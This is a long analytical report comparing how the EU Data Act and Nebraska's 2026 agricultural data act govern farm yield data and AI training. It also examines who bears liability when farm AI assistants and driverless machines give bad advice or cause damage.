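It is not entirely clear that the Act covers a yield map. According to the preamble, it covers raw readings and data processed just enough to be understandable, such as flow rate, position and speed. It does not cover information "inferred or derived" through further investment, particularly by complex proprietary algorithms. The yield calculation is simple arithmetic, so farmers have a good argument that the map is covered. A manufacturer could reply that its software combines several sensors and corrects for moisture in a proprietary way. Even if that argument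 succeeded, the farmer could demand the underlying readings and recalculate the map.

A nitrogen plan based on those maps is derived data, so the company can keep it unless the contract provides otherwise. The Act's separate rules on switching cloud services might help, because they cover a service's output as well as the customer's input. But they exclude the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, and it is unclear whether a farm platform counts as a cloud service.

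### Sending the data to another company

Farmers can also have the manufacturer send the data straight to another company, at no cost to themselves. The manufacturer may charge the recipient reasonable compensation, including a profit margin. If the recipient is an independent small or medium-sized business, the charge can't exceed the cost of making the data available.

The recipient may use the data to build a competing service but not a competing machine. A software start-up could use readings from a Deere combine to compete with Operations Center. AGCO could display the same readings on its own platform but could not use them to design a competing combine.

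The largest technology companies, which the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", cannot receive data under this right. Read strictly, the rule also stops a gatekeeper from accepting readings that a farmer has requested and downloaded. The rule gives smaller software companies some protection but limits farmers' choice of AI tools.

The right to transfer data should weaken lock-in, because farmers who change platforms can take their readings with them. But it won't raise the price of pooled data.

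### What the manufacturer may do with it

A manufacturer may use non-personal data from a machine only under a contract with the user that makes the purposes clear. These purposes can include developing new products, or pooling data from many customers and selling what the company derives from it, provided nobody can recover an individual customer's data.

Training an AI model fits easily within product development, so the Act allows it if the contract does. Farmers can negotiate narrower terms or ask for payment, but a single farmer has little bargaining power, and nothing in the Act plainly stops a manufacturer from making its standard terms a condition of using its online services.

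The Act does rule out one use of data that farmers have feared since 2014. A data holder may not use non-personal machine data to work out a user's economic situation, assets or production methods in a way that could undermine the user's commercial position. The preamble, which guides interpretation but is not itself binding, gives two examples from farming. A company that knows how well a farm is doing should not use that knowledge against the farmer when negotiating to buy the crop. It also should not add the data to a database of yields for the coming harvest if that could hurt the farmer indirectly. Contract terms that take away users' rights under this part of the Act are not binding, so farmers probably cannot sign the protection away.

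None of the American voluntary texts goes this far, but the ban will be difficult to enforce because a farmer who gets a high quote for seed cannot see what the dealer looked up before quoting the price.

The ban also has a gap for seed companies. If a farmer has Deere send combine data to a seed company's platform, the seed company is a recipient, not the data holder. It may use the data only for purposes agreed with the farmer. The Act forbids it to draw conclusions about the manufacturer's economic situation, but not about the farmer's. A seed company with broad enough terms could argue that it may consider yields when setting prices. Rules against profiling individuals might help a farmer who runs the business in their own name. A seed company that collects readings through its own device in the cab is probably a data holder, in which case the full ban applies.

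Farmers can challenge some contract terms as unfair. The Act presumes a term unfair if, for example, it lets the company use a farmer's data in ways that significantly harm the farmer's legitimate interests, or stops the farmer from getting a copy of the data. This protection applies only to terms that one side imposed, meaning the other side tried to negotiate them but could not influence them. The company must prove that it did not impose the term, but a farmer who clicked "I agree" without objecting may not be protected. The rules cover contracts made after 12 September 2025. From September 2027 they will also cover older contracts that have no end date or that run until at least January 2034.

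### Trade secrets and the planned amendments

A manufacturer normally cannot refuse to share data just because some of them would reveal its trade secrets. It first has to identify the secret data and try to agree with the farmer on ways to keep them confidential. If they can't agree, or the farmer breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold those data. Even when a farmer does everything asked, the manufacturer may refuse in exceptional cases if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. It has to explain any refusal in writing and notify the national authority.

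This exception shouldn't matter much for a yield map, since a manufacturer would struggle to claim data about a farmer's own harvest as its secret. It matters more for engine readings and calibration settings, which an independent mechanic may need but a competitor could use to learn how the machine works.

On 19 November 2025, less than ten weeks after the Act began to apply, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amendments. They would make it easier for companies to refuse data requests if their trade secrets might reach businesses linked to countries with weak legal protection, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

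National governments disagreed over how far the Act should protect trade secrets. Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France wanted stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In comments circulated through the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, Czechia objected that a June draft would make the exemptions "widely applicable" and undermine the Act's main principles. It preferred the text of 29 May, as did the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2026), by contrast, called for excluding trade secrets from the Act altogether. It argued that having to prove economic harm case by case creates legal uncertainty and undue burdens.

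If the law allowed what the confederation wants, companies could label readings as secret and withhold them without showing any harm. Farmers would then have to dispute the label, which is difficult for someone who hasn't seen the data.

The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position includes protection for trade secrets and would let companies train AI on personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. This could affect farmers because some farm records, such as those showing which employee drove a tractor and when, count as personal data.

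None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate. A June draft from two of its committees would add provisions on oversight of the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The package would also narrow public bodies' power to demand data from companies, a part of the Act that some farmers may dislike. Public bodies can currently use this power in an emergency and, under stricter conditions, for other public tasks such as official statistics. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Commission's proposal would limit it almost entirely to public emergencies.

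### How Europe enforces the Act

If a manufacturer refuses a farmer's request, the farmer can complain to the national authority, alone or with other farmers, and can also go to court. If the company agrees, the farmer can take certain disputes, including those over trade secrets, to a certified settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. If the farmer wins there, the company pays all the fees and the farmer's reasonable expenses. A farmer who loses does not have to reimburse the company unless the farmer acted in bad faith.

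Each EU country sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A company answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment. How strictly the law is enforced against a large tractor maker may therefore depend on one country's regulator.

The European Commission has opened a helpdesk for companies and authorities that are unsure how to apply the rules (*Commission launches Data Act legal helpdesk*). National authorities must report to the Commission each year on refusals based on security or on serious harm from disclosing trade secrets. Those reports should show how often companies use the exceptions. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by September 2028.

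### Ownership in Nebraska

Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), an agricultural producer "is the owner, and has control" of agricultural data from their farm, land, device or equipment. European legislators had avoided the word "owner". The Nebraska legislature passed the bill 49–0 on 10 April 2026, and the governor signed it four days later. The same bill contains a separate law on the safety of conversational AI.

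Agricultural data here means agronomic, weather, land, livestock, management and sustainability data, including yield data, that someone could reasonably link to a particular producer. Companies that hold the data get a "nonexclusive right of control", which they may use only to provide services, maintain equipment or do processing the farmer has authorised. They must also keep the data reasonably secure.

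A company may not sell the data without the farmer's express written consent. It must ask for that consent clearly and separately from its main terms, so accepting a long contract to open a planting map does not count as consent. From 1 January 2027, every new contract that involves collecting or processing agricultural data in Nebraska must include the ban on sales without consent.

The act voids provisions that waive or limit its requirements, so a contract that merely omits that clause would probably remain valid, although the company would have broken the law. The National Agricultural Law Center, which publishes legal research for farmers, interprets the act more broadly, as voiding any contract without the clause.

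The act also doesn't change the terms of existing contracts, which limits its effect on farmers who already use a platform. If a company posts new terms online and the farmer keeps using the service, a court might treat this as a new contract, but the act doesn't specify whether it is one.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, by asking a court to stop a violation or to impose a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Companies get 45 days to correct a missing contract clause or poor security before they face a penalty, but they get no grace period if they sell data without consent.

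The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a company sold the records of 2,000 farms in one deal, it might owe $1,000 for the deal or $2 million for the farms. Either way, the money would go to the state, not to the farmers. Farmers might be able to sue for breach of contract once their contracts contain the required clause, but the company would argue that the act makes enforcement by the attorney general the only remedy.

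### What the Nebraska act leaves out

Nebraska's definition of a permitted "service" includes repairs, remote diagnostics, warranty work, product improvement and "internal algorithm training". Companies can therefore train AI models on farmers' data without asking for separate consent.

Farmers don't own the models trained on their data either. The act does not count derived data as agricultural data, and it lists predictive models, reports and agronomic insights as examples of derived data. Suppose a platform company trains a model on yield maps from 1,000 Nebraska farms. The farmers own the maps, and the company can't sell them without the farmers' consent. But it can train the model on the maps and sell the model, and the act doesn't entitle the farmers to payment or a say in the sale.

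Companies and farmers could disagree about how far this permission reaches. The definition covers services provided to a producer, so a farmer might claim that a company may train only models that help it serve its customers. The word "internal" might also prevent a company from giving the maps to an outside AI developer for the developer's own use. A court would have to decide, and only the attorney general can bring a case under the act.

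The act excludes aggregated data only if nobody can reasonably link it to a farm, but it excludes derived data even when the farm is identifiable. A report that ranks a named farm's fields by profitability is derived data, so on a literal reading, a company could sell that report to a landlord or lender without the farmer's consent, but not the yield map behind it. This seems contrary to the legislature's stated aim of protecting the data's economic value, and a court might avoid the result by reading "derived" narrowly.

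The definition also leaves unclear who owns some prescriptions. Prescriptions count as agronomic data, which the farmer owns, but a prescription that a company's software calculates from yield maps also looks like derived data, which the farmer doesn't own.

Machine data appears to fall almost entirely outside the act. Fault codes, engine temperature and fuel pressure do not fit easily into any of the six categories, though they make up much of what a tractor sends to its manufacturer and are central to the European law.

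BCLP's *Nebraska Enacts First of Its Kind Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the Act's definition of a sale broad because it covers any exchange for something of value. The exceptions are also broad. Transferring data as part of a merger or bankruptcy does not count as a sale, and neither does sharing it with an affiliate, so Deere could pass records to its lending arm and Climate LLC could pass them to Bayer.

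The act also counts buying a commodity from the farmer as a service, so a grain buyer that holds a farm's records can apparently use them in connection with the purchase. The act does not bar the buyer from using them to negotiate a lower price. The preamble to the European law gives nearly this case as an example of what companies should not do.

### The rights that disappeared

The 2025 draft was much stronger. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Nebraska Signs First-in-the-Nation Agricultural Data Privacy Act Into Law* (2026), a company would have needed written consent to process a producer's data at all, not just to sell it. Farmers could have withdrawn their consent in writing, and the company would then have had 30 days to delete the data. The draft would also have barred companies from withholding services, discounts or rewards from farmers who refused. It listed 14 kinds of data, including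 maintenance, usage and GPS data, and did not expressly exclude aggregated or derived data.

Legislators dropped the rights to withdraw consent, to have data deleted and to be free from discrimination. ArentFox Schiff describes this as a move from a consent-based model to a property-based one. Farmers became owners but lost most of the practical ways to say no, even though owners normally have more power than people who have merely given consent. Ownership is limited if the owner can't stop a company from using the data or make it delete its copy.

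No witness opposed either version, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). Senator Mike Jacobson, the bill's sponsor, had support at the February 2025 hearing from the state's agriculture department, the Nebraska Farmers Union and Kevin Kenney, who spoke for himself. The equipment dealers, the Nebraska Cooperative Council, the state's natural resources districts and a working group of farm leaders were neutral.

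A year later the committee held a hearing on a rewritten version, which it then revised again. The Farmers Union still supported the bill, and the governor's office, the Nebraska Farm Bureau and the state's corn growers testified for it too. The cooperatives and the natural resources districts moved from neutral to supportive. John Deere, the equipment dealers and an association of agricultural businesses stayed neutral.

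The committee recorded the witnesses' positions but not their arguments. Some of the changes would suit groups that came to support the bill. The final act expressly preserves the duties of natural resources districts, and it treats buying a commodity as a service, which is convenient for cooperatives that buy their members' grain. This doesn't show that either group asked for the wording. The act would require Deere to change little, which makes its neutrality easier to understand.

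Some objections to the draft were also reasonable. A company can't predict a breakdown for a farmer who refuses to share machine readings, so a strict ban on withholding services would have been unworkable for some products. Companies can delete a yield map within 30 days, but may not be able to remove its influence from a model they have already trained. Legislators could have dealt with both problems through narrow exceptions, for example by letting companies withhold only services that need the data, and letting them keep a trained model if they deleted the original map.

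### One yield map under both laws

The table covers a farmer who owns a connected combine, harvests their own field and signs a new contract with the platform in 2027. It assumes that the yield map is non-personal data and that the EU has not yet amended its law.

| | EU Data Act | Nebraska act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see it? | The farmer has a right to a copy. The manufacturer may use it under a contract | The farmer owns it, but has no stated right to a copy. The company may use it for services, and its affiliates may receive it |
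| Who may sell it? | The farmer. The manufacturer may pass it on only to fulfil its contract with the farmer | The farmer. The company needs separate written consent, with exceptions such as mergers |
| Can the farmer move it? | Yes, free of charge, to any company except a gatekeeper | Only if the contract or the company allows it |
| Who may train a model on it? | The manufacturer, if the contract allows it, and any company the farmer authorises | The company, because training counts as a service |
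| May the company use it to gain an advantage over the farmer? | Not if it could undermine the farmer's commercial position | The act has no general ban |
| Who can take action? | The farmer, through an authority or a court | The attorney general |

Neither law gives the farmer a simple right to stay on the platform while refusing AI training. The European law comes closer, because the company needs a contract that covers the use and a court can strike out unfair terms. Nebraska's act does not require a contractual limit on AI training, so the farmer would have to negotiate one.

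The answers change if a hired contractor harvests the field. The Data Act ties the rights to the machine, so the contractor is the user. The farmer who grew the crop would have to ask the contractor for the map or have a contract that provides for it. Nebraska's definition of a producer includes the owner or renter of the land as well as the owner of the equipment, so the farmer and the contractor could both claim to own the same map. If the farmer rents the field, the landowner could make a claim too. Nebraska's act has no rule for choosing among these claims, so farmers would still be wise to settle ownership in their leases and harvesting contracts.

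### Bills elsewhere

ArentFox Schiff reports that Nebraska's act has inspired similar bills in Colorado, Iowa and Missouri. The Iowa and Missouri bills would go further than Nebraska's act by giving farmers rights in "transformed" data, which includes data that a company has analysed or pooled.

Missouri's House Bill 3409 would give each farmer a share of the transformed data in proportion to the raw data they contributed, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 farms, a farmer who bargained alone could expect only about $1. A proportional share would be worth about $999, because it depends on the average value of a farm's data rather than on what the last farm adds.

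A right to a share doesn't guarantee payment, though. Someone would have to measure each farm's contribution, and a company with 100,000 customers might need to deal with 100,000 part-owners before it could sell a model. Companies might respond by leaving Missouri farms out of their training data. They would lose little by doing so, for the same reason that each farm's data is worth little to them.

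Iowa's proposal, an amendment to a bill on farm equipment repairs, would give farmers "full ownership rights" in transformed data, including the right to copy and sell it. Full ownership makes sense for a nitrogen plan for one farm, but it is harder to apply to a model trained on many farms, because they cannot all be its full owner. The National Agricultural Law Center reported that the amendment had passed a vote in the Iowa House, while the Missouri bill had received no formal vote. In August, BCLP still described both states as pursuing such laws.

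Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska proposed a federal farm data bill in September 2026. A national law could give farmers the same rights in every state, which no state can do alone. Nebraska's act covers only data collected, produced or generated in Nebraska, so a farmer with fields on both sides of the Kansas border may own the yield map for the Nebraska field by statute but have only a contract for the Kansas one.

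### What companies have changed

The clearest response to the European law is that Deere now publishes what its machines record and how often. It also has a form for requesting data that its ordinary software links do not supply. Before the Act, owners had no general right to this information or the additional data. Whether the form helps farmers depends on how quickly Deere answers and how complete the files are.

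Deere's Farmer Data Commitment, which promises not to sell farm data, is harder to attribute to the new laws. Deere published it about six weeks after the Nebraska act took effect and 11 days before the European design duty began, but the company also launched an AI assistant the same day and may have been more concerned with persuading farmers to use it.

For a company that already promises not to sell farm data, Nebraska's law mostly makes that promise legally binding. It could matter more to a smaller provider that planned to sell customers' records, or to the buyer of a failed start-up, which would take over the data but still need consent to resell it. BCLP advises companies to trace where they hold Nebraska data and to rewrite their standard contracts before January. They won't need to build an export tool or a deletion process to comply. The act also doesn't require Deere to give farmers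 in Nebraska the machine readings that it has to give farmers in France.

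## Who answers for an AI system's advice and actions on the farm?

A farmer who follows bad advice from a farm platform will usually bear the loss, because the contract disclaims liability for the result and the company holds much of the evidence the farmer would need to prove a claim. The farmer has a better chance of recovering the loss if a machine does visible damage, such as when a driverless tractor runs through a fence.

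Farms in 2026 use three kinds of AI: assistants that answer questions, camera systems that determine where to spray, and machines that drive themselves.

### Assistants

JD, which Deere began releasing to selected US customers in September, answers typed questions inside Operations Center. John Deere (2026) suggests asking how this year's fuel use during tillage compares with the last three years, or when to harvest based on past trends. *Deere launches Into AI Race With 'JD'* (Reichenberger, 2026) describes a demonstration in which someone asked why a field had more weeds than usual. JD searched years of the field's records and offered five possible causes.

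JD draws on planting records, yield data, weed maps from See & Spray and old owner's manuals. It can also use other manufacturers' data if the farmer can load it into Operations Center. A large language model turns this into an answer, but Deere won't disclose which one, so farmers can't look up how well it does in public tests. *From spreadsheets to AI* (Oitzman, 2026) reports a product manager saying that the company reserves the right to swap the model as the technology improves. The same question may therefore get a different answer next spring.

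Reichenberger reports that Deere will not use the data it collects to train JD or any other AI system. This promise goes further than Deere's Farmer Data Commitment, which does not rule out training. But Deere improves See & Spray with images from customers' sprayers, so the promise must cover less data than it seems to. Farmers would benefit from having the promise written into their contracts, since neither Nebraska's law nor the EU's forbids such training outright.

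Jahmy Hindman, Deere's chief technology officer, told reporters that Iowa State University provides independent testing, but the remarks Oitzman quotes include no results. Farmers can check some answers themselves, such as a fuel total, more easily than others, such as the best harvest date.

When records are incomplete, John Deere's AI assistant JD asks the farmer for the missing data instead of guessing, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *約翰迪爾推 AI 助理 JD 整合農場數據助農民精準耕作* (2026). That prevents errors from guesswork, but complete records can still be wrong, for example if nobody calibrated the yield monitor.

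Bayer gave its assistant, E.L.Y., to its own staff first. CropLife's *Why Bayer’s Agronomic AI Isn’t Just Smart — It’s Trusted* reports that 120 agronomists had it by autumn 2023 and 800 sales representatives got it later. Bayer built it on existing language models. By Bayer's own measure, the first version, which used only public agronomic data, was 40% more accurate than a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. Bayer has since trained the model on internal data, results from its trial network and its agronomists' expertise. In December 2025 Bayer had not yet released a version for farmers, according to Agroempresario's *Bayer leans on 117bn data points and a decade-long digital foundation* (2025). Farmers may still get its answers through a sales representative, perhaps without knowing that an AI system produced them.

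Syngenta added its Cropwise AI to the app of Golden Harvest, one of its seed brands, in 2024, according to AgWired's *GHX 2.0 with Cropwise AI Offers Answers* (2024). Syngenta says the system draws on more than 20 years of weather history, soil data and over 80,000 observations of crop growth stages. It also says the popularity of its wider Cropwise platform gives it access to a "huge array" of data. This suggests that customers' records contribute, but doesn't establish which records trained the model.

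### Cameras and driverless machines

See & Spray acts without giving advice first. The driver chooses whether to switch it on but can't review each decision about where to spray. Farmers can't inspect the model, but they can check the field for surviving weeds a week or two later, so the system's mistakes are easier to find than those in a fertiliser plan.

In August 2025, John Deere completed its purchase of GUSS Automation, whose sprayers drive themselves through orchards using satellite positioning and laser sensors (John Deere, 2025). One employee can supervise several sprayers at once, so safety depends partly on that employee's attention.

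After an accident, the most useful evidence would be what the sensors detected in the few seconds before it. John Deere's list of machine data, published under the EU's Data Act, includes position, speed and when automation was on, but doesn't mention camera images. With the listed data, a farmer could show that a tractor was driving itself when it hit something, but not whether the obstacle was visible to its cameras.

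### A nitrogen plan that fails

Suppose, with invented numbers, that FieldView recommends 40 pounds less nitrogen an acre than a farmer normally uses on 1,000 acres of corn. The farmer expects 200 bushels an acre but harvests 180. At $4 a bushel, the shortfall is worth $80 an acre. The farmer saved $24 an acre on nitrogen, at 60 cents a pound, so the net loss is $56 an acre, or $56,000 in total.

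The contract is the first obstacle. In its Australian FieldView terms, Bayer guarantees no results, recommends that farmers check all information before using it, and says that use of its recommendations is "at your sole risk". It excludes lost profits and caps its total liability at what the farmer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the subscription cost $499, the farmer could recover at most that amount, less than 1% of the loss. Under the same cap, a farmer using a free assistant could recover nothing.

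The farmer also agrees to cover claims against Climate arising from the farmer's use of the service. If a landlord who takes a share of the crop sued Climate over the poor harvest, Climate could try to make the farmer pay.

Other terms are similar. Climate FieldView tells South African users that its recommendations are estimates and that it isn't acting as their agronomist. The farm app OneSoil calls itself "a decision support tool" in terms held by Farm Data Principles.

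Australian farmers keep some rights that the contract can't remove. Bayer acknowledges in its terms that customers may be entitled to compensation for reasonably foreseeable loss if the service fails. But a poor crop doesn't prove that the service failed, and the farmer would probably have to show that Bayer had not taken due care, for example that it had used the wrong soil data.

Good advice can also lose money. Suppose the lower nitrogen rate gains $15 an acre in four years out of five and loses $30 in the fifth. The average gain is

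(0.8 × $15) − (0.2 × $30) = $6 an acre a year

so a sensible adviser would recommend it, and one farmer in five would regret following it in the first year. A farmer who wants compensation has to show that the advice was bad when the company gave it, not just that it turned out badly.

### Warranty and product liability

US law on the sale of goods gives farmers limited protection. Sellers normally make an implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but a clearly worded contract can remove it. It is also unclear how far these rules apply to online software subscriptions. Advertising can create a warranty if it is specific enough, but companies word it carefully. Syngenta, for example, projects yield improvements of "up to five percent" from its seed recommendations, so a farmer who gains nothing can't easily claim that the company broke a promise.

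Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a limit on liability that they consider grossly unfair. In *Martin v. Joseph Harris Co.* (1985), a US federal appeals court let Michigan farmers recover losses from diseased cabbage seed, although the sales contract limited them to the price of the seed. The farmers had no way to detect the disease before planting. A farmer could argue that a faulty AI model is just as hard to detect. But it's much harder to identify what is wrong with a nitrogen recommendation than to identify a fungus in cabbage.

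In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about refunds. The ruling supports the idea that a company can't treat its AI assistant as a separate party. The passenger could prove the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's own policy, but a farmer who doubts an AI system's nitrogen recommendation has no document that states the right amount.

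Product liability law lets people recover for harm from defective products without relying on a contract, but it mainly covers injuries and damage to other property. In most US states a buyer can't use it to recover lost profits alone, so the $56,000 would usually remain a contract matter. If a driverless tractor hit a neighbour's truck, however, the neighbour could sue the manufacturer, and FieldView-style caps wouldn't apply because the neighbour had never agreed to them. The neighbour could also sue the farmer. Having a person supervise the tractor makes it safer, but the manufacturer might then argue that the supervisor ignored a warning and should share the blame.

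The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly count software as a product. They let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect. But they compensate only individuals, and they exclude damage to property used solely for work. A farm worker injured by a driverless sprayer could therefore benefit, while a farmer could not use the rules to recover losses from a poor corn crop.

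### Who has the evidence

To win, the farmer in the example would have to rule out drought, disease, poor seed and a badly set spreader. Different people hold the records that could rule out these causes.

| What the farmer needs to know | Useful record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| What information did the model use? | Yield maps, soil tests and weather estimates from that day | The farmer has some, the platform has the full set |
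| How did it reach the rate? | The model version and its settings | The platform |
| Did the machine apply that rate? | Application map and fault codes | The farmer and the machinery maker |
| What would the usual rate have yielded? | Strips of the field left at that rate | The farmer, if there are any |
| Did the same advice fail elsewhere? | Results from similar farms | The platform |

The last record may be the most important. If 200 farms with similar soil followed the same advice and all had disappointing harvests, the model is a likely cause. Only the company can see that pattern, because each farmer sees only their own harvest.

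The company also has more control over the records than the farmer does. Deere may disclose a customer's data to defend itself in legal proceedings, and may delete data at its discretion once a service contract ends. A farmer who sues in the United States can demand the company's internal records, but the lawyers and experts could easily cost more than $56,000. Farmers with the same complaint could share the costs if they could find one another. The EU Data Act would help farmers get the machine's readings, but it doesn't give them the model that produced the plan. Bayer has published a statement on how European users can get the data from FieldView devices.

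The evidence is harder to assemble when two companies' systems are involved, as when a farmer uses Bayer's link to send a FieldView script to a Deere machine. If the planting rate is wrong, Bayer could blame the transfer or the machine, and Deere could reply that the script came from Bayer. In its Australian terms, Bayer already disclaims liability for losses from other companies' services. The application map can settle part of the dispute by showing whether the machine followed the script. The Deere repair order should also help by giving farmers fault codes and stored readings.

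Farmers can produce the best evidence themselves by leaving a few strips at their usual rate. Bayer's terms allow this kind of yield testing for the farmer's own use. But it takes extra work at a busy time, and a farmer who trusted the plan enough to use it may not see why the test was needed until after harvest.

### Advice from a company with something to sell

Syngenta's assistant began as a sales tool. Marston and Masis write in *Syngenta develops a generative AI assistant to support sales representatives* that it was meant to "accelerate their sales reps' ability to place Syngenta seed products" with growers. Few farmers would be surprised that a Golden Harvest app recommends Golden Harvest seed, but it is harder for them to allow for the seller's interest when the question is how much to buy, or whether to buy anything.

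Seeding rates are an example. Bayer uses FieldView to advise farmers on planting density for its short corn, Preceon. Suppose a bag of 80,000 seeds costs $300 and the platform recommends 38,000 seeds an acre instead of 34,000. The extra 4,000 seeds cost

4,000 ÷ 80,000 × $300 = $15 an acre

or $15,000 on 1,000 acres. With corn at $4 a bushel, the farmer needs another 3.75 bushels an acre to break even. Bayer sells more seed either way. The higher rate may well be right for a short plant, but the farmer is asking the seller.

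Disease diagnosis raises the same problem. Syngenta's chatbot in India serves over two million farmers, who can send a photograph of a sick plant and receive a diagnosis and product recommendations with "95% accuracy", according to AFDJ's *AI and digital tools designed to unlock full farm potential*. This could mean that the chatbot is right about 95% of plants that need treatment and 95% of those that don't. In that case, if 100 of every 1,000 photographed plants need treatment, it recommends a product for 95 of them and for 45 plants that don't need one, so nearly a third of its recommendations are unnecessary. If half the plants need treatment, which is more plausible when farmers photograph only plants that look ill, the share falls to 5%. Syngenta could reduce it further by making the chatbot more cautious, but it would then sell less.

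In the American Midwest, Syngenta is combining its crop protection products with AI crop scouting from Taranis, and planned to expand the programme through retailers in 2026, according to Business Wire. Retailers who sell pesticides share Syngenta's interest in finding something to treat.

Deere doesn't sell seed or herbicide, so it has less reason to distort advice about them, but it does sell machines. *'A whole other level of analysis,' John Deere reveals AI assistant* (Daily, 2026) reports that farmers can ask JD which of their machines is most efficient. The answer could influence a purchase worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. JD might favour Deere's machines without anyone intending it, because Operations Center has more detailed records of them. Deere has a subtler conflict of interest with See & Spray, because it bases its fee on the area left unsprayed and so earns more when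 the cameras find fewer weeds. Farmers would notice surviving weeds, which limits how far Deere could take advantage of this.

Rosado and Vogliano claim that farm platforms often favour certain seed or pesticide brands. Their study draws on company documents, policy papers and earlier research, and they did not test any recommendations. The lower seeding rates that Farmers Business Network often recommended are more informative. We would expect such rates if seed companies recommended too much seed, but the network was competing with those companies and sold inputs itself, so it wasn't neutral.

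A proper test would give several platforms the same field records and compare their recommendations with the results of independent trials. It would need to measure how much profit a farmer loses by following a recommendation instead of buying the best product in the trials. Counting how often Bayer's software picks Bayer's seed isn't enough, because that seed may be the best choice.

The contracts could hinder the test. Climate (2016) prohibited users of its US products from making "competitive comparisons". Bayer's later Australian terms forbid benchmarking only if its purpose is to develop or promote a competing product. A university could probably run the test under those terms, but a competitor, which would have the strongest motive to pay for it, would need Bayer's consent.

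### The companies' reply

Hindman told reporters that "farmers must always be the final decision makers". Deere lists human control among JD's core values, according to The Packer's *Meet “JD*, and Bayer tells FieldView users not to make decisions based on its recommendations alone. This is reasonable up to a point, because the farmer knows things about the field that no platform has recorded and can ask an agronomist for a second opinion. Most farmers also don't yet rely on these tools. In a McKinsey survey cited by 商傳媒, only 17% used generative AI.

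But a farmer also makes the final decision after talking to a human agronomist, and that doesn't excuse careless advice. The argument also fits poorly with how Deere sells the product. John Deere says JD helps turn data into "actionable recommendations". Deere staff say it does in seconds an analysis that could take an expert weeks, and Shawn Feikema, a Minnesota farmer who has used JD, told Deere that it "allows me to make a decision faster". Anyone who checked each answer thoroughly would lose much of the time saved.

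Human oversight may get weaker. JD mostly analyses data for now, but Deere wants it to create work plans and field boundaries too. A farmer who approves a finished plan on a phone still makes the final decision, but with less thought than a farmer who worked out the rates.

The companies can also argue that bad advice would cost them customers. That works only if farmers can tell that the advice is bad. Suppose it costs 5 bushels an acre every year, and weather and other causes make yields vary by about 25 bushels (one standard deviation) from year to year. For the loss to be twice as large as the random error in the average, a farmer who simply watched the yearly totals would need

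(2 × 25 ÷ 5)² = 100 seasons.

A farmer would learn much more from one year of side-by-side strips than from the yearly totals, though only about how the advice did in that year's weather. If the difference between paired strips varies by only 10 bushels, 16 pairs are enough, and the farmer could plant them all in one year.

Farmers who notice bad advice may stay with a platform because leaving means losing the field history that improves the advice. In the earlier invented example, that loss came to $15 an acre. Bayer values the longer relationship, since its *Connecting field data to drive decisions and outcomes across every acre* advertises FieldView as turning "one-time interactions into durable, outcome-driven partnerships".

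A seed company still risks losing customers. A farmer who spends over $100 an acre on seed can buy from someone else next year without leaving the platform, and that would hurt Bayer far more than a cancelled subscription. The farmer can also open a free account elsewhere and compare the advice. These checks work best on large, obvious mistakes and do little about a seeding rate that is slightly too high on every farm.

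Companies can choose to accept more responsibility, as Bayer, BASF and Deere have done with their guarantees. Under Bayer's guarantee, a farmer whose yield fell short by 20 bushels an acre would have received $80 an acre at a price of $4 a bushel, without having to prove what was wrong with the model.

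## What does the farm case show about AI data and control in other industries?

By default, the largest AI companies don't train models on their business customers' data. Most farmers lack that protection, so the farm case is a poor guide to some parts of the AI industry, though a better one to others. Sauvagerd and colleagues compared farm platforms with those for taxis and hotels. The other parallels are inferences from contracts, court rulings, a scoring study and competition inquiries, none of which concerned farming.

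### Does owning the data give a claim on the model?

In Nebraska, farmers own their yield maps but not the models that companies train on them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also keeps ownership of its models, but its business customers own more than farmers do. Under its services agreement, they own both what they put in and what the model produces, while an Australian FieldView customer owns the yield maps but the company that provides FieldView owns the analyses and recommendations.

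Owning the output doesn't give the customer any part of the model. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause from OpenAI's January 2026 business terms that gives customers "only a limited right to use the Services". Customers may also face limits on how they use their output. Archived terms on the website of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbid customers to train competing AI models through its service without approval.

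Business customers' main protection is a limit on how AI providers may use their data. OpenAI may not use their content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, the company "may not train models on Customer Content". Google promises its cloud customers that it will not train or fine-tune AI models on their data without their permission or instruction.

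Such a clause would work even if nobody owned the data. Nebraska gave farmers ownership of their data but no say over training. Someone negotiating a data contract in another industry would probably gain more from a list of permitted uses than from a statement of ownership.

OpenAI also accepts some legal risk that FieldView's Australian contract passes to the farmer. Under its *Service terms* (2026), the company covers customers who use its programming interface against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, with some exceptions.

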